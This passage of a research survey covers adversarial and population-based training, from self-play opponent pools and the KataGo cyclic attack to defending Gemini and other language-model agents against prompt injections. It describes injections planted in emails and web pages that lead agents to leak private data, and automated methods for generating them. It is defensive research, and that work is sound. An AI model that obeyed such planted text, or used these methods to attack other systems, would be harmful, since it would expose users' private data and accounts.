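The cheapest remedy is to save old versions of the opponent and pick one at random for each match. Bansal and colleagues tested how far back to go. If the opponent's latest version is number *v*, their rule draws a version at random between δ*v* and *v*. Setting δ to 1 gives only the latest opponent, and setting it to 0 gives the whole history. They trained a sumo wrestler under each of four settings and played the four against one another at many points in training:

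| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid: won | Humanoid: lost | Ant: won | Ant: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Newest fifth | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newest half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

The remaining games were draws. Training only against the latest opponent produced the fewest wins with both bodies, although it didn't produce the most losses with either. The best setting depended on the body. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing from it. With only four wrestlers per body, the small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 25% and 63% is large enough to take seriously.

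Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, compare other rules for choosing opponents. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, always trained against its best version so far, which a newer version replaced only after beating it. Zhong and colleagues instead train several pairs of players at once and match each player with the current opponent that is hardest for it. They report that players need fewer games to learn this way. But finding the hardest opponent takes a lot of computation, because *n* pairs have *n*² matchups to test in every round.

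Past versions of one opponent also come from the same training run. The runner that Gleave and colleagues defeated had trained against randomly chosen old versions of its blocker. Those blockers had earned no reward for stopping the runner if they were lying on the ground, so replaying them was unlikely to prepare the runner for an attacker that never stood up.

### Policy-space response oracles

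Lanctot and colleagues proposed a more systematic method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). "Policy" is the usual word for a trained player's strategy, and an "oracle" is any procedure that finds a good response to a given opponent. PSRO keeps a pool of policies for each side and works out how often each one should appear in training:

1. Start each pool with one policy that moves at random.
2. Play every attacker in the pool against every defender and record the average results in a table.
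3. Treat the table as a small game in which each side chooses a policy from its pool, and calculate a set of probabilities for each side. One option is the Nash equilibrium of this small game.
4. Train a new attacker against defenders drawn with those probabilities, and a new defender against attackers drawn in the same way.
5. Add both to their pools, fill in the missing results, and return to step 3.

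The choice in step 3 determines what kind of training this is. Putting all the probability on the newest opponent gives the loop in which each side answers only the other's latest version. Equal probabilities give fictitious play. Using the Nash equilibrium gives an older method called double oracle, which quickly solves rock-paper-scissors:

| Round | Each side's pool | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response to add |
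|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None does better |

In round 2, a player who gave all past strategies equal weight would train against an even mix of rock and paper. Double oracle ignores rock because paper beats it, so no sensible opponent in the small game would choose it. Double oracle reaches the exact equilibrium in three rounds, whereas fictitious play needed thousands to come close.

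Double oracle with exact best responses always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player game with finitely many strategies, but in the worst case it has to add every possible strategy first. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate responses, so this guarantee doesn't apply to neural networks. Lanctot and colleagues worried that a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents would be unprepared for situations those opponents never create, so they gave every policy in the pool a minimum chance of being chosen.

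The laser tag experiments used a faster approximation that trains ten levels of policies in parallel. The loss from pairing agents across runs fell from 34% to 5.5% on the small map and from 72% to 15% on the larger one. On the larger map, training five levels gave a loss of 15.6%, almost as low as with ten, while training three gave a loss of 24.6%.

These results came from agents that could use their whole mixture of policies. When the agents used only the top-level policy, which is closer to what a developer would deploy, the loss rose to 14.7% on the small map but fell to 11.8% on the larger one. A single policy from this kind of training can evidently cope with unfamiliar agents much better than one that trained with a single partner.

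PSRO's results were less impressive in Leduc poker, where exploitability can be calculated exactly. PSRO improved faster at first, but a neural-network version of fictitious play eventually became less exploitable. PSRO's players won more against a set of fixed opponents, though. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that PSRO may give up some precision to adapt to a range of opponents. That seems a poor tradeoff for a defender that expects a determined attacker.

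PSRO also takes a lot of computation. Each new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game, and with *K* policies on each side the table has *K*² entries. Researchers are still trying to reduce the number of games needed, for example in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026).

### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II, a war game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Its training added opponents, called exploiters, whose purpose was to find weaknesses in other players. In the design that Vinyals and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2019, there were three main agents, one for each of the game's three races. Each had one main exploiter and two league exploiters, making twelve learning players in all. The league also kept frozen copies of past players:

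| Player | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | When it resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself in about 35% of games, past players in 50%, and past main exploiters or players it can no longer beat in 15% | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | The main agents, including past versions | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or time runs out | Every time a copy joins |
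| League exploiter | Past players of every kind | When it beats all of them in over 70% of games, or time runs out | With 25% probability when a copy joins |

Resetting the exploiter returns it to a network trained to imitate human games. Main agents also play more often against past players that beat them than against those they beat easily.

The league addresses forgetting and overfitting separately. It counters forgetting by keeping frozen players with old strategies in the main agent's training. To counter overfitting, it uses main exploiters, which are nearly fresh attackers after a reset and can look for a new weakness without building on the trick that worked last time. They don't need to be good all-round players.

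Such a league takes a lot of computing power. According to *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), AlphaStar used 3,072 cores of Google's specialized AI chips and 50,400 ordinary processor cores for 44 days. Han's team at Tencent tried a smaller copy of the league, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, which generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few types of unit. The researchers suspect that the players didn't explore enough.

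To get more variety, they trained separate networks on human games that featured particular units or strategies, and used these as starting points for new exploiters. Other exploiters resumed the training of earlier ones. After 57 days on 144 graphics processors, the resulting agents won 35 of 36 games against four expert human players. The researchers had also added hand-written rules and a new training method, so we can't tell from this record how much the new exploiters contributed. Much of the league's added variety came from human games, so a developer without a collection of them would need another source of different strategies.

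### Whether populations lower exploitability

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods of training players for the video game Street Fighter II without human games to imitate. The researchers rated the players on their results against one another, then trained a new attacker against each method's best players. Each table cell gives the figures for the players on the left and right of the screen.

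| Method | Training steps (millions) | Rating | Fresh attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players learning independently | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| AlphaStar-style league | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The league's players were rated 340 to 600 points higher than the independent learners, after about 14 times as much training. Yet new attackers beat both kinds of player almost every time. People could also beat the trained players fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as blocking and then kicking low at the right moment.

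The players all started from a model trained only against the game's built-in opponent, and attackers beat that model 99% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore read the results as some improvement in robustness. The improvement is very small, and the ratings would have been a misleading measure of it. However, attackers that win nearly every game can differ in how long they had to train, and training against a population might make attacks take longer to train without preventing them.

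Czempin and Gleave (2022) measured that drawback in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. Their method alternates between training *n* opponents against a frozen defender and training the defender against all *n* of them. The opponents have the same design and goal and differ only in their random starting weights. Each player, including the defender, trains for 25 million steps. The researchers then froze the defender and trained fresh attackers against it for up to 50 million steps.

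In a zero-sum version of laser tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to get ahead of a defender trained by ordinary self-play, and almost twice as many to get ahead of one trained with 80 opponents. But the 80 opponents and their defender had trained for about 2 billion steps in total, compared with 25 million for self-play. The developer therefore used roughly 2 billion extra steps to add somewhat less than 15 million to the attacker's training.

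The protection didn't last, because attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained defenders on average. Against the self-play defenders, attackers' average results got worse after about 20 million steps, so self-play looked more robust by the end of the longest attacks. Czempin and Gleave think attacker training may be less stable against self-play defenders. Some of these defenders were very robust and others very weak, so a developer can't rely on getting a robust one.

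Training against a population of opponents worked better in Simple Push, a game in which one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to infer it from the first player's behavior. The players could also send each other messages, which an ideal player would ignore but an attacker could use to confuse its opponent. When a defender had trained against two opponents, an attacker needed at least as many training steps to beat it as the defender had trained for. Adding more opponents, up to 16, made no clear difference.

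Czempin and Gleave suggest that a small pool of opponents is enough in Simple Push because the game has only a handful of broad strategies. They conjecture that the number of opponents a defender needs depends more on the number of strategies than on the size of the game. A contest between language models might then need a manageable pool if most attacks are variants of a few tactics, but a huge one otherwise. They also argue that the extra computation is often tolerable, because developers can limit how often outsiders query a model and usually have more computing power than a casual attacker. They concede that this is unlikely to stop a sophisticated attacker such as a government.

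### Populations for language-model agents

A language-model agent uses tools such as a web browser or an email program, which exposes it to prompt injections hidden in the pages it reads. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such agents against a population of attackers. Their system, ARLAS, gives the agent a web task and some invented personal data, such as a password. At each step, the attacker adds text to the page. The attack succeeds if the agent puts any of that data into one of its actions.

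ARLAS picks the agent's opponent uniformly at random from all saved attackers. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so it earns no reward for repeating tricks that work only on older agents. Before the contest, both models learn from successful examples produced by larger models, because otherwise neither would succeed often enough to learn much.

To test what the population added, Wang and colleagues trained another agent only against the latest attacker. They then played the finished models from both runs against each other on new tasks. The table shows how often agents built on Gemma 3, with 12 billion weights, leaked data:

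| Attacker | Original agent | Agent trained against the latest attacker | Agent trained against all past attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the latest-attacker run | 11% | 10% | 6% |
| From the population run | 55% | 41% | 34% |

The bottom row favors the population-trained agent, which had faced earlier versions of that attacker. In the top row the other agent has that advantage, and the population-trained agent still did better. This is fairly good evidence that training against a population helps an agent resist an attacker it hasn't faced, although a leak in 34% of tasks is far from safe.

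The other results are weaker. On AgentDojo, a separate set of tasks and attacks, leaving out the population raised the attack success rate from 5.4% to 6.6%, slightly worse than the original agent's 6.3%. But SPAG, an earlier method adapted for comparison, also reached 5.4% without a population, which weakens Wang and colleagues' conclusion that training against one is critical. With Qwen3, which was harder to attack to begin with, the contest left the agent somewhat more vulnerable to the final attacker, which succeeded on 17% of tasks, compared with 12% against the original agent.

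*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps past versions of both the attacker and the defender as training opponents. Old attackers expose the defender to earlier attacks again, and old defenders expose the attacker to different ways of using the tools. The attacker used for testing can revise its next injection after seeing how the agent responded to the last one. It succeeded against the original Qwen3.5-9B agent in 41.3% of cases. Training both sides without past opponents reduced this to 28.1%, and adding past opponents reduced it only slightly further, to 25.8%.

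The saved attackers proved much more useful for collecting examples. Zhang and colleagues used them to attack two stronger models, kept the cases in which those models completed the task safely, and trained the defender to imitate them. This lowered the attack success rate to 0.2%. A further experiment varied the defender's starting point and the attacks used to collect examples, while holding the amount of training constant:

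| Defender's starting point | Examples collected under fixed attacks | Examples collected under saved attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Model trained in the contest | 9.0% | 0.3% |

Both the contest and the saved attackers helped, and combining them worked best. But the method depends on having stronger models to imitate, which the developer of a leading model may not have.

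Zhang and colleagues also froze the finished defender and resumed training one of the attackers from the contest. The attacker's success rate never rose above 0.6%. That is encouraging, but the attacker shared the defender's base model and started from a strategy it had already learned. The researchers acknowledge that attackers built on other models might find weaknesses that theirs missed.

One of their own tests suggests that this concern is real. GPT-5.4 wrote attacks for AgentLAB, a separate benchmark. They succeeded against the original agent in 37.4% of cases, against the agent from the contest in 15.8%, and against the finished defender in 14.1%. The final stage of training had nearly eliminated successful attacks by the contest's own attacker, but it barely helped here. The tasks were different too, so the change of attacker may not explain the whole gap. The finished defender did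 well on some other outside tests, including one where the success rate of fixed injections fell from 22.7% to 2.0%. Still, a defender can overfit to a pool of opponents as well as to a single one.

Adding more opponents from the same method may not solve this. Each new attacker starts from similar weights and earns the same reward, so all of them may miss the same weakness. In the Core War experiments, even separate runs with different starting programs gradually behaved more alike. Czempin and Gleave ask whether a smaller pool would work as well if its members were trained to differ. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) varies the tasks and types of attack instead, while OpenAI's GPT-Red trains its attacker against many defenders. Human testers and attackers built on unrelated models also add variety, and they are especially valuable if the developer keeps some out of training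 to test the finished defender.

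## Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

A defender can beat every attacker in a pool and still have a weakness that none of them found. Tseng and colleagues tested this in Go by running nine rounds of iterated adversarial training on a program that plays far better than any human.

The researchers chose Go because robustness ought to be easier to achieve there than almost anywhere else. Each game has a clear winner, so there is no judge model to fool. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, whereas a jailbreak can be almost any text. The program plays so well in general that a loss can't be blamed on a lack of basic skill, as a simulated robot's might be. Unlike a chatbot, which has to refuse some requests and answer others, a Go program doesn't have to trade usefulness for robustness.

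### KataGo and the cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A connected group of stones survives as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program explores promising continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined. With one visit, KataGo plays the network's first choice. More visits give it more chances to catch a mistake, so a win rate against KataGo means little without the number of visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December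 2023 version needs only 64 visits per move to outplay the best humans.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights, and it used the network's outputs to predict KataGo's replies during its own search. Because the attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game to the full program, the researchers first matched it with early versions of KataGo that used no search. They moved it to a harder opponent whenever its win rate passed a threshold.

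Their first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search, and a hand-written rule stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it learned the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. "Cyclic" refers to the shape of the group, not to strategies that repeat in a cycle. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

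The cyclic attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, or about 10% by Tseng and colleagues' later estimate.

Yet human amateurs can beat this attacker, even though they lose to KataGo and KataGo loses to the attacker, so a single ranking of skill can't explain the results. This loop includes one of the strongest Go players in the world, although some researchers had argued that such loops become rarer in games like Go as players improve.

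The weakness also affects other superhuman Go programs. Without any retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then used its method, without computer help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, already knew that Go programs misjudged such positions. Writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* on a Go forum, he recalled finding the same misjudgments in other programs around 2020 or 2021. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their attacker did.

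### Three definitions of robustness

No Go program will ever be unbeatable in the strict sense, because perfect play is out of reach. Tseng and colleagues therefore proposed three more practical standards.

A program has *human robustness* if it doesn't lose games that a person could have saved. In the hypothetical test, an all-knowing observer can hand some of the program's moves to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The definition applies to a stated set of opponents, since otherwise one could always invent an opponent that resigns as soon as a human takes over.

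*Training-compute robustness* is the smallest amount of compute needed to train an attacker that wins a chosen share of games against the defender. The attacker is not allowed to use more compute per move than the defender. Experiments can only put an upper limit on this number, because an undiscovered attack may need less compute. For a win rate of 50%, the compute used to train the defender is an upper limit, since training a second copy of the defender would produce an opponent that wins half the time.

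*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a defender's results improve as it searches more. The researchers compare this with how quickly it improves against a copy of itself that has a fixed number of visits. If it needs much more search to beat an attacker than to beat the copy, search isn't correcting the weakness efficiently.

A program can be robust under one definition but not another. For example, it might make a mistake that any amateur would avoid, but only against an attacker that takes a lot of compute to train.

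### Repairing KataGo with hand-made positions

Wu began his own repair in December 2022 by setting KataGo's training to start 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack under way. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more examples. According to a comment in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, the network's evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

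The repair worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against KataGo with just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues continued this contest with newer versions of KataGo. The table includes the earlier result for comparison.

| KataGo version | Attacker | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
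|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | Original cyclic attacker | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | A different retraining | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Between the last two rows, Wu added positions from the December attacker to KataGo's training, and that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The researchers then retrained an older attacker to win 75% of its games, which took only the equivalent of 293 days' work by one V100 graphics processor. Overall, they report that further training raised the original attacker's win rate against the repaired program from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence.

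They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. They trained this attacker from an early version of the original one, saved before it had discovered the cyclic attack. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits. After Wu added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training, the attacker won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version.

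Hand-made positions are a good way to stop a known attack. But each fix covered little beyond the examples it included, and a person had to recognize the problem before creating the positions.

### How the nine rounds worked

Iterated adversarial training replaces the hand-written positions with an attacker that keeps searching for new ones. Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 KataGo as defender *v*₀ and the original cyclic attacker as *a*₀, and trained the defender first in each round.

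Games against the attacker made up 18% of the defender's training games but only about 10% of its training data, because the defender trained on both sides' moves in self-play but only on its own moves in games against the attacker. The researchers chose 10% after trying several shares. At 20% or more, KataGo often became much weaker at ordinary Go, and at 5% or less it learned to resist the attacker more slowly.

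Once a defender's win rate had levelled off, the researchers picked the saved version that did best against the attacker, preferring versions from a stretch where the results were steady. In the first four rounds, the attacker played partly trained versions of the new defender before it faced the finished one. From round 5 on, it faced the finished defender from the start, at first with only 4 visits. In every round, the attacker moved on to the next opponent once it won often enough, usually 75% of games. Its training ended when it won most games at a chosen number of visits, or when the researchers decided it had used enough compute. The table shows the GPU-days used in each round and the highest number of defender visits the attacker reached in training.

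| Round | Training the defender | Training the attacker | Most defender visits reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. The researchers think a poor choice of early opponents wasted 420 GPU-days of this in round 4. Excluding the ninth attacker, which no defender trained against, the ratio is still about 15 to 1. A developer running such a loop would therefore use nearly all the compute to find the next attack.

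### Later defenders remembered the earlier attacks

The researchers played every attacker against every defender. With at least 16 visits, each defender could usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. With 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to beat its latest attacker in more than 95% of games. With only 4 visits, every defender remained vulnerable.

The problem therefore wasn't that the models forgot earlier opponents or cycled through the same strategies. The defender probably avoided both because it learned from a very large store of recent games, which still held the games from all earlier rounds. The researchers hadn't planned this, but it had much the same effect as training against saved copies of old attackers. The attackers' store was smaller and lost each round's games during the next, yet new attackers could usually beat older defenders too.

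If the series had stopped after round 8, the matrix could also have made the defender look more robust than it was, because the attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their own defenders once those had 16 visits or more. The ninth attacker, which trained for longer, could beat every defender in the series, even at high visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck refining the first approach that partly worked.

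### Attacking the final defender

The ninth attacker, *a*₉, continued training from the earlier attackers in the loop. To see how an attacker from outside the loop might do, the researchers also trained two against the finished defender, *v*₉, without using any of the defenders in between. One started from the same early, pre-cyclic version that had led to the gift attack, and the other from the finished original attacker, so neither started from random weights.

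| Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₉, from the loop | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| *a*₉, from the loop | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Fresh, from the early version | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Fresh, from the early version | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Fresh, from the original attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Fresh, from the original attacker | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

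The fresh attackers used 600 visits, slightly more than the defender's 512, but this doesn't explain their success, since the first attacker still won 13% of games without any search. Both used versions of the cyclic attack, even though the defender had spent nine rounds training against cyclic attacks.

The defender fails the test of human robustness. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur who took over at the right moment could defend against these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring before the attacker could capture the ring.

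How much extra search helps the defender depends on the attacker. Against the fresh attackers, searching eight times as much took it from losing heavily to winning about 95% of games. Against *a*₉, it still lost 42% of games even with 65,536 visits, and it needed more search to beat this attacker than to beat a copy of itself.

Most of the defender's compute, 21,681 of 28,296 GPU-days, went to KataGo's original training, which had nothing to do with robustness. The original attacker and the contest itself added the other 6,615. The first fresh attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of the defender's total but about 21% of what the defence had added. That is still much less compute than the defence used, and someone who already had the original attacker could have produced the second one with only 211 more GPU-days.

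The 4% and 5% win rates at 4,096 visits are encouraging, but they don't establish that the defender is safe at that level of search. The success of *a*₉ shows that an effective attack existed and that the fresh attackers hadn't found it. It is hard to tell whether longer training would have helped them. Both had stopped improving by the end of their training, but the original attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits.

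### Replacing the network

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. Each layer of a convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points. A large ring can stretch across much of the board, so Wu suspected that KataGo's network had learned a local way of judging groups that failed on larger ones. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly.

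Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go from scratch through self-play. It was weaker than KataGo, but they estimated that it reached the level of the best human players with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. They then retrained the original cyclic attacker against it. The attacker won 78% of games, even when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

This attack took a relatively large amount of compute, with 409 GPU-days of retraining compared with 563 to train the transformer. But even without retraining, the original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged a ring that the researchers built on an 11-by-11 board, where seeing the whole board should be much easier. The convolutional design evidently isn't the sole cause of the weakness, although a deeper transformer might have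 done better.

A mixture of the two designs looks more promising. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Each network played the original cyclic attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring, 30 times per opening. The attacker beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%. That is a large improvement, but the attacker was fixed and had trained against a different program. Training KataGo on hand-made positions had reduced the same attacker's win rate to zero, but a retrained version of the attacker still beat it.

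### Why the repairs didn't carry over

All nine attackers in the loop used the cyclic attack, varying the size and position of the ring and the arrangement of stones inside it. A person would see these as small variations on one idea, and someone who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop them all. But the defenders seem to have learned to stop each variation more or less separately.

Wu thinks KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that works when a group branches like a tree but fails when it loops back on itself. In the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*, he points out that the network handles similar problems well without a large ring but consistently fails with one. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he adds that ring-shaped groups are very rare in ordinary training games, so the network applies rules of thumb from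 ordinary groups. Ring-shaped groups can fool people too, but people usually understand the idea after a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of nearly every combination.

Tseng and colleagues attribute the weakness more to self-play. In self-play, a program's opponent is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way, so it has the same blind spots, and neither side has much incentive to build a ring or learn how to attack one. This explanation fits the spread of the weakness across programs trained in similar ways. It fits Ju and colleagues' results less well, because their convolutional network learned from a million human games, without self-play, and still lost most of its games from the ring positions. If rings were rare in the training games, that would explain both cases.

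The contest may also have lacked variety. Each attacker started from the one before, and the first was already an expert in the cyclic attack. The gift attack came from an earlier starting point, which suggests that the attackers might have found other kinds of weakness if they had started from different places. Different starting points wouldn't have been enough on their own, since the one that produced the gift attack also produced another cyclic attack on *v*₉.

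Tseng and colleagues suggest two main ways forward. The first is to train attackers with much less compute, so that a defender can face many more of them. They suggest this because the defender in the nine rounds could quickly learn to beat any fixed attack, but had to wait for the next one. The second is to change the training method, for example by using PSRO or by letting the defender keep learning during an attack.

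### What the defence achieved

The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat when it used a lot of search, which is a serious obstacle for an attacker with limited compute. After 2,223 GPU-days of training, the original attacker beat the undefended program in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The second fresh attacker started from the original one, trained for another 211 GPU-days, and won only 5% of games against the defended program.

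The defence seems to have helped very little when the program searched less. The first fresh attacker was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the undefended program. So the claim that adversarial training made attacks require more computation is right for high visits but doubtful for low ones. Someone using the defended program could get much of the benefit by always giving it several thousand visits, as long as the opponent didn't have an attacker like *a*₉.

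The defended program also lost a little of its ordinary strength. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games. The defended program was still far stronger than any person, with an estimated rating of 5,017 compared with 3,877 for the highest-rated human in history.

The hand-made positions seem to have narrowed the range of attacks that work. The retrained attacker that beat the December 2023 KataGo built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original attacker had varied it more. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with the retrained attacker's method at 512 visits. But he won on his third attempt at 4,096 visits with a simpler version that had a larger ring, taken from the attacker trained against the May 2024 program. Narrowing the range of attacks evidently gives little protection if one of the remaining attacks is easy enough for a person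 to copy.

### KataGo since 2024

Wu says in the Go Magic interview that the added examples have taught KataGo to judge correctly the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can be combined with so many other features of a position that some arrangement will probably still fool the network, and nobody knows a reliable way to rule this out.

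KataGo's design also changed in 2026, with the release of networks based on transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports that they play significantly better at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results against attackers. The newest KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates don't apply to these networks. Greater strength alone is a poor reason to expect greater robustness, since their own transformer became more vulnerable to the original cyclic attacker as it improved during training.

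## Training production language models against an attacking model

Most of the compute in the Go contest went into finding the next attack. Developers of large language models also need compute to search for attacks, but across a much wider range, and the biggest companies have begun to do this. Their models now read email, browse the web and run code for users, so anyone whose text a model reads has a chance to misuse a user's accounts.

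### Google DeepMind's defence of Gemini

A prompt injection is *direct* when it comes in a chat message and *indirect* when it comes in material the model retrieves, such as an email or a web page. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's work on the indirect kind. In the main tests, a user asks Gemini to summarize an email or a calendar invitation that contains planted text. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a function that sends the user's private data to the attacker. Nobody has to judge how harmful a reply is, so this score is harder to manipulate than those in jailbreak contests.

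The researchers generated attacks with three automated methods. TAP and a method called Actor Critic produce readable text, while Beam Search builds strings of random text fragments. The attacker can't see the user's private data, so a single injection has to work across many conversations. In every setting, at least one method found an injection that worked in over 70% of test cases against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce.

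The researchers then used these methods to write many thousands of successful injections and placed them in varied, made-up conversations. They paired each one with a reply in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these pairs, with some reinforcement learning as well. This was roughly one pass through the loop, since attacks on the old model became training data for the new one.

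When the researchers replayed 1,799 prompts with injections written against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then reran the three methods directly against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the best injection from each method worked on the two models. The fine-tuning data included the email function but not the calendar function.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
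|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The attack success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points across the six comparisons, which is a real improvement, but it barely fell for TAP attacks on the calendar function. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without the second round of attacks they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was much more robust than it is.

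Even the second-round results may overstate the model's robustness, because the model had already trained on attacks from the same three methods. The researchers acknowledge this and say that nobody can quantify the protection against unknown methods.

Ending the prompt with a warning not to reveal private information was much simpler and did more against the worst of these attacks. With the warning, TAP's success rate on the calendar function was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. The warning could get in the way when a user wants to share private data, and the researchers suspect that it works better in their simple tests than it would against more complex attacks. They recommend using both kinds of defence together.

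The researchers also found that adversarial training did no noticeable harm to Gemini's general abilities. Over more than a year of testing successive versions, they saw large gains in ability but no comparable gain in robustness. Some models that were better at following instructions were also easier to attack, presumably because they followed the attacker's instructions better too.

### The GPT-Red loop

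OpenAI trains the attacker as well. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, an early public account from December 2025, describes how OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent. GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, applies the idea on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues trained it with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest published run of its kind devoted to safety. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame are earlier, smaller projects of the same kind.

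GPT-Red and a group of defenders train at the same time. Each iteration has seven steps:

1. The system draws an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve. The place might be the body of one email, and the goal might be to make the defender send a password to an outside address. GPT-Red also receives information that a real attacker might have, such as the user's latest message.
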